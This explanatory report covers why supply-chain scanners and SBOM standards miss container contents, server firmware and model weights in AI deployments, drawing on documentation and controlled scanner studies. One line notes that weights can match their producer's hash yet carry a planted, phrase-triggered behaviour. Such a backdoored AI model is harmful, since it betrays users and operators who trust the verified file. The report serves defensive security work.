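# Supply-chain scanning gaps for AI systems: container images, firmware and model weights

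## What supply-chain scanners do and what an AI system is made of

A supply-chain scanner examines the parts of a software system for known vulnerabilities, malicious code or signs of tampering. Nearly all software contains third-party components, mostly open-source libraries, and a flaw in one library becomes a flaw in every product that includes it. Organisations run scanners to find which of their systems contain such a flaw. The most common method, software composition analysis (SCA), identifies third-party components and matches them to lists of known vulnerabilities.

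The usual argument for SCA is Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library that became public in December 2021. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) reports that more than 10 million software projects contained the flawed library as a hidden dependency. A patch existed after 16 days, according to *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026), yet a US government review board thought the flaw might persist for a decade or longer. Many organisations could not tell where they had the library, and finding it was harder than writing the fix.

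Software composition analysis (SCA) works on the ordinary libraries in an AI system. The system also depends on container images, the firmware of the servers that run it, and model weights, which are the learned numbers that determine what a model does. SCA was developed for packages, which are pieces of software with a name, a version number and usually an entry in a public registry. Weights and firmware mostly lack such an entry, and a container image can hold many files that belong to no package.

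### An ordinary scan, step by step

A scan begins with existing lists of packages. On Debian or Ubuntu Linux, the package manager keeps a text file, `/var/lib/dpkg/status`, that names every package it has installed. Each installed Python package has a `METADATA` file with its name and version. In source code, developers list the packages their program needs in a manifest, and often a lock file fixes the exact versions.

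A scanner reads different lists of packages depending on what it is scanning. According to *Programming Language*, a documentation page for the open-source scanner Trivy, the tool reads lock files and Python's `requirements.txt` in a code repository, but in a container image it reads the metadata of installed packages instead and ignores any `requirements.txt`. Some tools can also recognise certain programs without a list. Anchore's *Capabilities*, which covers the paired open-source tools Syft and Grype, lists several dozen well-known programs, including curl and nginx, that Syft can recognise from the executable file itself.

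The scanner uses these records to build a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and partner agencies abroad, describes an SBOM as a nested inventory, in which components have subcomponents that may have subcomponents of their own. The dominant file formats are SPDX and CycloneDX.

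Every entry then needs an identifier that a database can search. One common kind is the Package-URL, which gives the ecosystem, name and version. For example, `pkg:pypi/requests@2.20.0` means version 2.20.0 of the library requests from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Another is the Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), which gives the vendor, product and version. Syft looks for a CPE in the official dictionary and, if it finds none, guesses one from the package's metadata, according to Anchore's *CPE Generation*. Similar CPEs can cause false matches. In an example from Anchore's *Supported package ecosystems*, a Python package named `docker`, a library for communicating with the Docker container software, can match vulnerabilities in Docker itself.

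Grype, the matching tool in Anchore's pair, then looks up the software in a database chosen by how the software was packaged: the Linux distribution's own security feed for operating-system packages, GitHub's advisories for language packages, and the US National Vulnerability Database for most of what remains. Many of the records carry a CVE, a public identifier for one known vulnerability in a named product and version. According to Anchore's *Grype*, the tool next compares the installed version with the affected range in the record (say, 1.0.0 to 1.2.5), drops the match if another record marks that version as unaffected, applies any exceptions from the user or the software's producer, and prints a report.

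None of this involves examining the library's code for the flaw, as an example in Trivy's *Vulnerability Scanning* shows. One of Red Hat's base images contains requests 2.20.0. CVE-2023-32681 affects versions of requests before 2.31.0, so the copy looks vulnerable by version number, but Red Hat had copied the fix into its own build of the old version. Trivy gets the right answer without examining the code, because it uses Red Hat's advisory for a package that Red Hat's package manager installed.

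With that approach, the scanner misses a flaw if the distribution's advisory is late or missing, according to the same documentation. Trivy's default settings allow some misses in order to reduce false alarms. Trivy also skips vulnerability matching for packages from third-party repositories, including NVIDIA's, because the distribution's advisories don't cover them. As a result, the vulnerability report for a GPU server can omit part of the software that drives the model's computation, though the gap may hardly matter on a web server.

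### Five questions about a component

"Scanning" can mean several different checks, and a product that performs one of them may perform none of the others. Someone who depends on a component might want to know:

- What is present?
- Does it have known flaws?
- Does it contain malicious code?
- Is it the file that its producer released?
- Does it behave as promised?

An SBOM lists which components are present, though its coverage may be incomplete, and CVE matching checks for known flaws. To find malicious code, a tool has to inspect the file for suspicious instructions or run it somewhere safe and monitor what it does. Checking that a file is the one its producer released requires a signature or a trustworthy hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if the file changes. Checking behaviour requires testing, and no test can cover every possible input to a language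 model.

Some commercial products list these checks separately. JFrog's *ML Models*, the documentation for model scanning in the company's Xray product, has separate rows for identifying a model, detecting CVEs and detecting malicious models. Xray identifies models from Hugging Face, the largest public site for downloading them, and checks them for malicious content. It identifies other model files but does not check them for malicious content. It does not detect CVEs in either group, on the grounds that models "do not have traditional software vulnerabilities". A buyer who saw only "model scanning supported" would not know which of these checks had been run.

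Known flaws and tampering can both give an attacker a way in. Log4Shell was a mistake by the library's developers, while tampering is a deliberate change to a component, such as the backdoor discovered in 2024 in XZ Utils, a compression package found on most Linux systems. The difference matters for scanning because an accidental flaw in version 2.20.0 of a library is normally in every copy of that build, so one public record applies to them all, whereas a tampered copy may exist on only one server.

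Suppose an attacker changes a few lines of the `requests` package inside one organisation's image and leaves the `METADATA` file alone. The scanner reads the same name and version, so it sends the same query and prints the same report. If the attacker also raised the version number, the report would show fewer problems than it did for the clean copy. A CVE match shows that a public record exists about software with this name and version, but not whether the bytes on the disk are the ones the record describes.

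XZ Utils is a partial exception. The attacker got the backdoor into official releases with distinct version numbers, so once an engineer had discovered it, a CVE could list those versions and scanners could flag them. Before the discovery, scanners had no CVE to match. If the attacker had instead altered a downstream copy of an older release, the CVE would not have helped.

The other questions also need separate answers. A file can carry a valid signature from its producer and still have a dozen known flaws. A weight file can contain no executable code, match the producer's hash exactly, and still produce a planted behaviour when a chosen phrase appears in the input.

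### Container images

A container image is a packaged file system that holds an application and what it needs to run. Chainguard's *What is the Open Container Initiative?* lists the parts of an image under the industry standard: file-system layers, a configuration, a manifest and, optionally, an index that points to versions of the image for different platforms. Each layer records the files added, changed or removed relative to the layers beneath it, and the container engine stacks the layers into one file system. The manifest identifies the configuration and each layer by its hash, so it is different from a developer's list of packages.

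The image as a whole also has a hash, called its digest. Quarkslab's *Digging into the OCI image specification* explains that the digest is derived from the hashes of the configuration and the layers, which are computed from their contents. Changing one byte in a layer changes that layer's hash, which changes the manifest and therefore the digest. A tag such as `latest` is a much weaker identifier because the publisher can move it to a different image at any time. An organisation that requests an image by digest gets exactly the same image every time, including any malicious code it contained from the start.

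### Firmware

Firmware is software stored on a hardware device to start or control it. CISA counts it among the components an SBOM can include. A GPU server contains a lot of firmware, and four pieces matter most for this report.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the motherboard with its own processor and operating system, and usually its own network connection. Administrators use it to remotely switch the server on and off, reinstall its operating system or update its other firmware, and it keeps working when the server is off. UEFI is the boot firmware. It prepares the memory and devices when the server starts, then hands over to the operating system, so it runs before any security software on that system. GPU firmware manages the chip, and network card firmware handles traffic and can often read and write the server's main memory directly.

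A container image holds none of the firmware running on the server. Containers don't have their own operating-system kernel either; they share the host's. Much of the firmware is stored in flash chips on the circuit boards, where a tool that scans a file system can't find it. However, drivers load some GPU and network firmware into the device at start-up from files on the host's disk. A scan of the host can list the package that supplied those files, but it doesn't cover the flash chips.

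### Weight files

The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and publishers usually split them across many files. Most of the weights people download are in one of three formats.

Pickle is Python's general format for saving objects. Older model files commonly use it, often with the endings `.bin`, `.pt` or `.pth`. It is dangerous because loading a pickle file can run code. Safetensors stores only numbers and descriptive data. A short text header before the numbers gives the name, type and position of each block. GGUF is a single-file format for running language models locally, often with the numbers rounded to save memory. It holds the weights, metadata and usually a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the model's input text.

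General-purpose scanners have begun to recognise model files. A July 2026 release of Anchore's *Syft* (2026) supports GGUF and safetensors, but only by listing them in an inventory. Anchore marks vulnerability scanning for AI models as "Unsupported at this time", and its list of recognised model files does not include pickle.

Syft's entry for a GGUF file contains the format version, file size, model architecture, number of parameters, remaining header data, and a hash, according to its data definitions on pkg.go.dev, a documentation site for Go code. The hash covers the header's metadata but not the weights. It is meant to help recognise the same model configuration in different places, and it is reasonable for that purpose. But if someone altered the weights and left the header and file size unchanged, these fields would stay the same.

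### An example deployment

Suppose an organisation wants to run a chat assistant on its own server, which has NVIDIA GPUs. It picks an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from Hugging Face and serves it with vLLM, an open-source program that runs language models and answers requests over a network.

vLLM's *Using Docker* gives a single command for this. The command fetches vLLM's official image by the tag `latest`, gives the container access to the GPUs, names a model, and mounts a directory from the host, the Hugging Face cache, inside the container. The weights live in that directory. They are not in the image, and if the cache is empty vLLM downloads them when the container starts, which may be long after anyone scanned the image. By default the container runs as root, so any code hidden in a model file would start with full rights inside it.

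The security team scans the image with a tool that relies on package lists alone.

| Part of the deployment | Where it is | What the scan does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu's package database | Image | Reads it |
| `METADATA` files of Python packages, including vLLM and PyTorch | Image | Reads them |
| The code inside those packages | Image | Never opens it; name and version stand in for it |
| Scripts and libraries copied in without a package manager | Image | Never opens them |
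| Model configuration, tokenizer, chat template and weights | Host disk, mounted at start | Never opens them |
| Kernel and GPU driver | Host | Never opens them |
| Firmware of the BMC, UEFI, GPU and network card | Mostly flash chips on the boards | Never opens it |

The scan report may be accurate about the packages and still mislead a reader who takes the absence of a finding as evidence of safety. CISA wants an SBOM to be complete enough that if a vulnerable component is not listed, the recipient can conclude that the vulnerability does not affect them. That conclusion is roughly fair for the Ubuntu packages in this image, but not for the weights and firmware, because the scan could not have listed them whatever state they were in.

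The team could widen the scan by pointing Syft at the cache directory, which would add inventory entries for safetensors files, and by scanning the host, which would add its operating-system packages. Whether the wider scan finds the weights still depends on how the organisation loads its model. AWS offers a vLLM image that can stream weights from cloud storage directly into GPU memory, so there may be no weight file on the server's disk to scan.

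## Why scanners leave these parts out: official definitions and product scope

Many scanners read the packages recorded in container images, and a few now list model files, so these parts are not always left out. Firmware usually needs a separate tool that can unpack it. The evidence here comes from documentation, which is a good guide to what developers built a tool to read but a poor guide to how much the tool finds. To measure that, researchers have to run scanners on known inputs, as they have done with five SBOM generators.

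### What current tools read

The README for Trivy (2026), version 0.72.0, lists what the tool can scan: container images, file systems, Git repositories, virtual machine images and Kubernetes (a system for running containers across many machines). Trivy searches these for packages, known vulnerabilities, configuration mistakes, exposed secrets such as passwords, and licences. Neither list includes firmware or model weights.

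Even for packages, Trivy's results depend on the available records. If a project specifies "version 3.0 or later" of a package and no lock file fixes the version, Trivy usually skips vulnerability matching for it. Trivy uses clues such as the vendor field in the package record to identify the third-party packages it skips, and its developers warn that these clues can cause both false alarms and missed vulnerabilities. Users can select a "comprehensive" mode that catches more vulnerabilities but also produces more false alarms. This mode only affects how Trivy handles packages.

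Syft looks further into an image. It records which shared libraries an executable imports and can use this to reconstruct a dependency graph even after someone has removed all the package information. It also recognises Linux kernels and kernel modules. For some packages, Syft copies the file hashes from the package manager's record, which Anchore cautions may not match the actual files. Syft can record the actual hashes separately. CVE matching does not compare the two sets of hashes, though doing so would expose a package whose files someone had edited, unless the attacker had also edited the package manager's record.

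Syft gained support for GGUF files in version 1.38.0. It can now take a model directly from a container registry, and Anchore's command help gives Llama 3.2 as an example. Grype still can't match Syft's model entries to vulnerabilities. Anchore's table of supported ecosystems has no row for firmware.

Among commercial products, JFrog's Xray does more for weights, since it checks some models for malicious content.

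### The 2026 Minimum Elements

CISA and its partner agencies published the current baseline for SBOMs on 29 July 2026. It replaced a 2021 list from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another US agency. NTIA asked only for top-level dependencies, whereas CISA asks for all components, including dependencies of dependencies. CISA counts firmware and AI systems among possible components and applies the baseline to all software. A buyer could reasonably expect an SBOM that follows this guidance to list the weights of a chat assistant.

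The detailed rules weaken that expectation. CISA says an SBOM "may exclude non-code files", although its author may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. CISA also defines a component's hash as the hash of an "executable component artifact".

A supplier can leave a 140-gigabyte model in safetensors format out of an SBOM by calling its files non-code, since they contain no executable code. If the supplier does list them, it is unclear what belongs in the hash field, because nothing in the files executes. Without a hash, someone could change the weights on the customer's server and every entry in the SBOM would still be correct. A supplier has a weaker case for omitting a pickle file, since loading one can run code, and GGUF falls in between because of its chat template. Safetensors is therefore the easiest of the three formats to leave out, even though it protects best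 against hidden code.

A missing model is also harder to notice than a missing detail about a model. CISA asks authors to state, for any missing field, whether they don't know the information or are withholding it, but this only helps with components that have an entry. If a model's entry has no hash, the author should write "unknown", and the buyer can ask why. Nothing prompts the buyer to ask about a model that has no entry.

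The guidance allows a stricter reading. CISA states that AI is software, so an author could treat the model as a component and hash its weights, whatever format the files use. But the agencies added no fields for AI systems and referred readers to separate G7 guidance instead. Because the text permits both readings, a buyer can't insist on the stricter one.

An SBOM can also miss components because of when it was generated. The new baseline has a field for the stage at which the author generated the SBOM, such as before or after the build. In the example deployment, an SBOM generated from the finished image could be accurately labeled "after build" and still not list the weights, because vLLM downloads them later.

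Firmware is code, so the exemption for non-code files doesn't cover it, but it can be hard to decide which product it belongs to. An SBOM covers the components of one product, and the BMC's firmware is part of the server rather than the chat assistant. The server's manufacturer could supply its own SBOM, and CISA allows SBOMs to link to one another if the recipient can open them all. But a software supplier can't link to the server's SBOM if it doesn't know which server the customer will use.

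CISA also added a digital signature to the baseline, but it covers the SBOM document, not the components. The signature shows who signed the SBOM and that nobody has changed it since. CISA treats checking the SBOM's accuracy and completeness as out of scope, though it suggests binary analysis tools as one way to find unlisted components.

### Competing definitions of a component

NTIA's 2021 list treated a component as a unit of software that its supplier defines. CISA keeps that idea by describing the producer as the entity that creates, defines and identifies the component. The company that makes a model can therefore decide whether the model's weights are one component, forty separate files or part of something larger.

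The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. Under the Act, a component is software or hardware intended for integration into an electronic information system. That covers both the BMC chip and its firmware. But the Act describes software as computer code, so it is debatable whether model weights count.

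The technical guideline on SBOMs from Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, comes closer to covering model weights. It has a field for whether a component is executable, so a file that doesn't execute can clearly be listed too.

A supplier could therefore list a safetensors file under the German guideline and omit it under CISA's baseline, while under EU law it is debatable whether the file must be listed. The European Commission contributed to CISA's document, but according to a note in CISA's guidance, not all of its elements reflect EU law.

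### The G7 list for AI systems

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a longer list of elements for an SBOM for AI. The French cybersecurity agency's page on the guidance, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (ANSSI, 2026), describes it as concrete advice on what organisations can reasonably expect from such an SBOM. The list has about 50 elements, to be used in addition to the ordinary SBOM elements, in seven groups: the SBOM itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Agencies from eight countries have issued related advice, including the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence*.

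The G7 list has an element for a model's hash. The working group defines it with the same phrase that CISA uses, "executable component artifact", but its example is the hash of "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts". The example makes it clear that weights count, but not which files the author should hash. A supplier could hash every weight file or only a configuration file and fit the example either way. If it hashed only the configuration file, an attacker could alter the weights without causing a mismatch. Syft's hash of GGUF header data has the same weakness.

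The working group defines "infrastructure software" as software specifically required to deliver and run an AI system, and lists firmware as the first example. A supplier could argue that GPU firmware meets this definition but BMC firmware does not, because ordinary servers also have it. The working group adds no firmware-specific fields, so an SBOM author would have to use the general fields for versions and hashes.

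The hardware entry in the G7 list is a link to an existing hardware bill of materials (HBOM), which lists the physical parts in a system. If nobody has made an HBOM for the server, the author has nothing to link to.

The working group says that its elements "are not mandatory" and create no requirements. It also says that an SBOM for AI is not enough by itself to improve supply-chain security. Organisations need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners and to sources such as security advisories. Tools like Grype can't yet make that connection for model weights.

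Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object in *Driving AI Transparency* that a list of "minimum" elements can hardly set a minimum if nobody has to meet it. They also find some elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended for organisations to fill in consistently. They propose 21 fields as a starting point for discussion. They define the model hash as any cryptographic identifier, or equivalent mechanism, that can uniquely identify a model version and support integrity checks, which avoids the problem with the word "executable".

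Friedman led the US government's SBOM work at NTIA and CISA, and the memo presents that work as the example to follow. So its complaint that the G7 agencies did not consult widely enough deserves some caution. Readers can check its objections to the wording against the G7 text without relying on his authority.

### Practical causes

These definitions explain what the author of an SBOM may omit, but not why scanner developers, who can choose what their tools read, have mostly left out weights and firmware. Some of the usual explanations are documented, and others are inferences.

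The best documented reason is that weights have no agreed package identifier. Anchore's table gives a Package-URL type for most ecosystems but none for AI. Syft's developers posted their early design in a forum thread that Anvitha (2025) started about AI support. Their example entry, for a copy of the language model Qwen3-Coder, had an empty Package-URL field and "unknown" as the version. They planned to consider a Hugging Face identifier later, once Syft had information about where a model came from, but a file on a disk doesn't reliably contain that information. The model's name is no substitute because, as Friedman and Leiserson point out, names may not be unique and organisations abbreviate or reuse them.

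The same example shows how hard it can be to say who made a model. The file's header gives the model's name and lists Unsloth as having quantized it (rounded its numbers to save memory). CISA wants exactly one producer for each component, while the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group allows several and counts companies involved in the original training, later training or fine-tuning. Two careful authors could therefore enter different producers for the same file, and an automated search by producer might find only one entry.

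A hash of the whole file would avoid the naming problem, and CISA accepts identifiers computed from a component's contents. But a hash helps find known flaws only if a database lists it, and every quantized version of a model is a different file with a different hash.

It is fairly safe to infer that weights have few CVEs, which fits JFrog's explanation that models lack traditional software vulnerabilities. Flaws in the programs that load models do get CVEs, and scanners can match those through ordinary package lists. The G7 list has an element for known vulnerabilities in a model or system, but its example is a link to the supplier's own security repository, which is less useful to a scanner than a database it can search automatically.

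It's hard to tell whether scanners omit these components because vulnerability records are missing, or whether the records are missing because scanners omit the components. Scanner developers have little reason to support a component that has no records, which in turn discourages security researchers from filing records that no scanner will match.

File size is a partly documented reason for these omissions. In their 2025 design, Syft's developers chose to read only a GGUF file's header because that is fast and avoids loading the weights. They also planned to leave the hash blank unless another step had already computed it. Friedman and Leiserson note a similar difficulty with hashing very large datasets.

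Hashing large model files is slow but practical. A disk that reads 500 megabytes per second can read 140 gigabytes in under five minutes. That delay would be a nuisance in a build process that runs fifty times a day, but it matters little when an organisation downloads a model once. For a model in a container registry, the manifest already holds a hash of each layer, so a scanner could record those hashes without reading the weights.

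The reason scanners leave out firmware has to be inferred from documentation of how the tools work. Syft finds components by matching file paths and file types, such as `*.gguf`, so it normally has nothing to match when firmware is stored in a flash chip. To scan that firmware, a tool would need another way to read the chip or a copy of the firmware from the manufacturer. Encryption is probably a further obstacle where manufacturers use it, since a scanner could obtain the firmware and still be unable to inspect it. Neither Anchore nor Trivy gives these as reasons for leaving firmware out.

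Divided responsibility may help explain why these parts are left out, though this is also an inference. In the example deployment, a product team might choose the model, a platform team build the image and a data-centre team update the server's firmware. Each team could run its own tools and reasonably assume that another team covers the rest. On a rented cloud server, the cloud provider manages the firmware and the customer may be unable to read it. Divided responsibility seems likely to be common, but neither the official guidance nor the scanners' documentation measures how often it occurs.

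The last explanation is that vendors supply CVE reports because buyers ask for them. The documents support a weaker version of this claim. Friedman and Leiserson describe the market signals for AI bills of materials as immature, with customers struggling to ask for useful information and toolmakers unsure which capabilities to build. Demand is much clearer for ordinary SBOMs, for which they cite a tracker with 88 related standards and regulations as of June 2026. None of this evidence covers what buyers put in their contracts, so the claim about CVE reports remains an inference.

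There is demand for more than CVE reports. According to Friedman and Leiserson, several companies sell AI bills of materials, and more than one major contractor claims to keep them internally, possibly in anticipation of government requirements. The memo also offers contract language that would require a supplier to keep an inventory of "software, models, datasets, retrieval resources, tools, and services". This wording would explicitly cover weights, but it doesn't mention firmware. A buyer who wanted the BMC in the inventory would have to argue that its firmware counts as software incorporated into the AI system, or name it in the contract.

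## Controlled tests of scanners on containers and dependencies

To measure how well a scanner works, researchers need a list of the components or flaws in the test material, compiled independently of the scanner. Several groups have built such lists for source code and container images. Scanners do well on software installed by a package manager, but much worse on software added any other way.

### Components planted in small programs

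Reichmann and colleagues wrote two small packages that only print their own name and version, then added them to test programs in different ways. They built and ran each program and treated the printed names and versions as the correct answers. After deleting the build products, they ran five open-source SBOM generators on the project: Syft, Trivy, ORT, Microsoft's sbom-tool and cdxgen, which comes from the publisher of the CycloneDX format. The 45 tests covered Python, Java, Go, PHP, Rust and C, for a total of 225 runs.

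| How the component got in | What the test did | Which tools found it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied code | Copied a source file into the project | None |
| Vendoring | Put the package's source in the language's dependency folder | All five in Go, but not in PHP |
| Managed package | Declared the package to a package manager | Most tools in most tests |
| Static linking | Compiled the package into the program | cdxgen and Syft in Java; none elsewhere |
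| Call to another language | Called the system's C library | None |
| Runtime linking | Loaded a compiled library when the program started | cdxgen and Syft, for a library in a plugin subfolder |
| Sideloading | Had the program itself load and run extra code | All five in Go; cdxgen and Syft in Java |

The Go results make the tools look more capable than they are. Go programs can't be compiled without a file that lists their modules, so even a plugin leaves a record. Java archives also carry standard metadata. The tools found almost nothing where no such record existed.

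To find out why, Reichmann and colleagues read the tools' source code. All five rely mainly on manifests and lock files, or on querying the package manager. Only cdxgen could search a program's source for dependencies, and only if the user enabled that option. A statically linked library comes from the machine that compiled the program, and a runtime library from the machine that runs it, so the project folder may not list either. Some tools can run the project's build scripts to get more information, but that means executing untrusted code, often on an important build server. cdxgen has already received a CVE over this risk.

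ORT stopped with an error when it couldn't find an expected lock file, whereas the other tools tended to produce an SBOM with no components, which a hurried reader could mistake for a clean result.

The researchers used default settings, so the results are a minimum. They also scanned project folders rather than container images, which matters for some of the failures. Syft and Trivy missed Python packages whose manifest gave no exact version, but an image contains installed packages, whose metadata includes the exact version. Copied and linked code lacks this metadata even in an image.

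### Perfect scores against lock files

Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2026) reached what looks like the opposite result in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*. They collected 2,414 open-source repositories in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP, and found or generated a lock file for about 1,900 of them. Syft and Trivy then correctly listed all of the more than 270,000 dependencies.

This experiment checked the tools' output against the lock file, which the tools had also read. The result shows that Syft and Trivy read lock files accurately. It can't show whether a lock file lists everything in the program, which the planted components tested. The two studies are compatible because a generator's list is about as complete as the records it reads.

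Those records are often poor. Zhou and colleagues could automatically generate a lock file for only 19% of the Python projects that lacked one, compared with 96% for Rust, partly because they used a single Python tool that many projects don't support. The `requirements.txt` for gym, OpenAI's reinforcement learning library, named 15 packages, but Syft and Trivy listed only the five with exact versions. After the researchers made a lock file, both tools listed 32, because the lock file included the dependencies of dependencies.

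### How an unpackaged file escapes an image scan

Suppose a developer compiles a library from source and copies the finished file into a container image. The library is an old version with a known flaw.

1. The copy instruction adds the file to a layer of the image. The package manager has no part in this, so its list of installed packages stays the same.
2. The scanner combines the layers into one file system and looks for package records at the paths where they usually are.
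3. The new file isn't a package record. Unless the scanner happens to recognise that particular library from its contents, it creates no entry for it.
4. With no entry, there is no name or version to look up, so the scanner never queries the vulnerability database about the library.
5. The report is the same as it would have been without the file. It normally doesn't list the files that the scanner passed over.

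The image's digest does change, but that only helps someone who has a trusted earlier digest to compare it with.

According to *ORCA* (Bufalino, Blaise and Secci, 2025), scanners don't simply read a program's version from its compiled file because there is no standard place to find it. Some programs store the version as text, and others compute it while running. Go is again an exception, because its compiled programs include a list of their dependencies. The researchers built a scanner that examines each layer of an image separately and searches the image's build history for downloads. On popular images, it accounted for a median of 40% more files than Docker Scout (Docker's own scanner) and Syft. This figure measures files covered, and the increase in flaws found could be much smaller or larger.

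Docker, itself a scanner maker, warns in *How to Generate an SBOM for Container Workflows* that tools that scan a finished image may miss statically linked programs, vendored dependencies and packages installed during intermediate build stages. It recommends recording components during the build, when more of this information is available. *A Landscape Study of Open Source and Proprietary Tools* (2024) had already found that generators produce SBOMs with little or no data when a project uses no package manager.

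*Software Dark Matter* (Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias, 2026) summarises a study by Kawaguchi and colleagues of more than 3,500 images from Docker Hub, the main public registry for container images. About half contained manually installed software, and prominent SBOM tools missed between 30% and 70% of those installations.

Much of the undeclared content in images and packages gets in by accident. Reddypalle and colleagues describe an image for acme.sh, a tool that obtains security certificates for websites, in which a broad copy instruction had included a configuration file with an access token that allowed changes to a GitHub repository. They also found 57 plugins for Jenkins, a program that automates software builds, that contained a different version of a library from the one they declared. An SBOM based on the declaration can list a safe version when the plugin contains a vulnerable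 one.

### Packages that scanners list but look up wrongly

A complete package list doesn't guarantee a correct vulnerability report. Debian often builds several installable packages from one source package. For example, `passwd` and `login` both come from `shadow`. Debian's security tracker records flaws under the source package, so a scanner that looks up `passwd` by name can miss a flaw recorded for `shadow`. The package database gives the source name, but not every tool uses it correctly. Amazon's scanner recorded `libelf1` as its own source package, when the real source is `elfutils`.

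*SBOMproof* (Bufalino, Blaise and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on 20 widely used images available in both Debian and Alpine Linux versions. It took the packages from each image's own records and the CVEs from the two distributions' security trackers.

| Vendor | Found of 261 CVEs in Debian images | Found of 78 CVEs in Alpine images |
|---|---|---|
| Anchore | 261 | 19 |
| Google | 261 | 7 |
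| Trivy | 261 | 11 |
| Docker | 198 | 9 |
| Amazon | 63 | 11 |
| Microsoft | 11 | 11 |

The perfect Debian scores are slightly weaker evidence than they appear, because Grype and Trivy get their data from the distributions, which also supplied the answer key. The Alpine scores may be too low, because many tools use an Alpine database that omits packages whose possible vulnerabilities are unconfirmed, while the answer key counts them. Even so, three vendors missed CVEs in the Debian images that three others found, and Microsoft's tools missed 250 of 261.

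The source packages also cause overcounting. Anchore's tools reported 1,276 findings in the Debian images, but only 263 distinct CVEs, because they repeated a CVE for every binary package built from the same source. Some of those packages may not contain the flawed code.

When the researchers generated an SBOM with one vendor's tool and scanned it with another's, the scanner always found fewer CVEs than it did with a matching SBOM, and in many combinations it found none. Trivy, for instance, ignored the Package-URL and took the package's name and version from an optional field, in Trivy's own format. Bufalino and colleagues wrote a translation program that recovered many of the lost findings. They tested Trivy 0.50.2, which is much older than the current release, so particular faults may have been fixed. A buyer who receives a supplier's SBOM would still be wise to check that their scanner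 can read it properly.

### Listed components that scanners skip

In *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners*, Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues (2026) wrote 16 SBOMs by hand, which removed the SBOM generator from the experiment. They gave these to seven scanners: Grype, Dependency-Track, dep-scan, Bomber, Snyk's command-line tool, FOSSA and Vulert. Most of the SBOMs listed a component with a known CVE to test whether the scanner would report it.

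In one test, where the component had a CPE but no Package-URL, only Dependency-Track reported the flaw. Snyk's tool warned that it had not checked the component, and the other five gave no adequate warning. FOSSA displayed the component and its CPE but had not used the CPE to look for vulnerabilities. When a component had no identifier, dep-scan found the flaw, Grype and Snyk's tool gave warnings, and the other four missed it without warning. Grype and dep-scan also skipped components with a valid Package-URL if a separate, optional version field was empty.

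These are deliberately awkward cases, and 16 SBOMs can't show how often they arise. But in four real SBOMs from a large European company, Rosso and colleagues found more than 100 components with no identifier. Some developers fixed bugs after learning the results, including one in how Grype handled CPEs.

This failure could defeat the purpose of listing weights and firmware in an SBOM. A Package-URL can't describe hardware, and Syft's early design for model entries left the Package-URL empty. An organisation could persuade its supplier to add the BMC and the model to an SBOM, load the file into a scanner, and see both displayed even though the scanner had checked neither. Developers could make this clear by having the scanner report how many of the listed components it looked up.

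### Disagreement and false alarms

Researchers can compare scanners with each other even when they don't know which vulnerabilities an image contains. In *Vexed by VEX Tools*, Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025) ran seven tools on 48 Docker Hub images: 32 chosen at random, eight with very high vulnerability counts, and eight that Docker Hub listed as having no vulnerabilities. Total findings ranged from 191 with Vexy to 18,680 with DepScan. All seven tools reported vulnerabilities in the images listed as having none.

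Trivy and Grype agreed most closely, sharing 69.4% of the findings that either tool reported. No finding was common to all seven tools. Giving the tools the same SBOM didn't make their results much more similar, but tools with similar vulnerability databases tended to give similar results, with a correlation of 0.88.

Some of this disagreement arises because tools use different identifiers. Churakova and colleagues counted two findings as the same only if both the vulnerability's identifier and the component's identifier matched, but one tool may use a CVE where another uses GitHub's identifier. Counting only findings with CVEs raised the overlap between Trivy and Grype to 76%. Scanners also disagree across 52,895 Docker Hub images, but disagreement doesn't show which tool is right. Agreement doesn't show that a scan is complete either, because two scanners that read the same package records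 can miss the same file.

Zhou and colleagues took 113 alerts from Grype and Trivy in 16 repositories and inspected the source code by hand to see whether each flaw applied. They confirmed nine, which gives a false-alarm rate of 92%. Ten of the alerts came from one Ruby project that used a few functions from a large web library. Nearly all the flaws reported there were in parts of the library that handle web requests, which the project never loaded.

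A "false" alert here usually means that the scanner identified the right library and version, but the program didn't use the vulnerable code. The sample of 16 repositories is small, and the researchers say they could have overlooked unusual ways to exploit a flaw. Checking whether the program called the vulnerable functions reduced the 113 alerts to 42 and kept all nine confirmed ones. In a separate automated test on 12 Go projects, the same kind of check reduced 121 alerts to 31. Go's vulnerability database lists the affected functions in a form that software can read, which most other databases don't.

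Reducing false alarms would give security staff more time for real ones, but it would not help with components missing from the SBOM, because those produce no alerts.

### AI serving images

None of these studies specifically tested AI serving images, and apparently no other published study has. Their results apply to such images only by inference, which is stronger for some parts of an image than for others.

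A good scanner should do best on the operating-system packages in vLLM's image, although *SBOMproof* covered only Debian and Alpine, and the image uses Ubuntu. Python packages such as PyTorch should also appear in the SBOM, because scanners can read their installed metadata.

Much of PyTorch is compiled code beneath a Python interface, and its metadata may not describe all of that code. A scanner can list a GPU library that arrives as its own package. It may miss the same library if someone has compiled it into another program, since no generator found the statically linked component outside Java. It may also miss the library if it is a loose file that Python code calls, since no generator found the C library in any language. Two images could therefore hold the same GPU library with the same flaw and get different reports, depending on how the library was installed.

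Custom builds add copied code. A team might patch vLLM for its hardware or copy a few files from another project, and the scanner would still look up flaws in the official release. Reichmann and colleagues cite a 2025 report of serious bugs in inference frameworks from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft as one example of harm from reused code.

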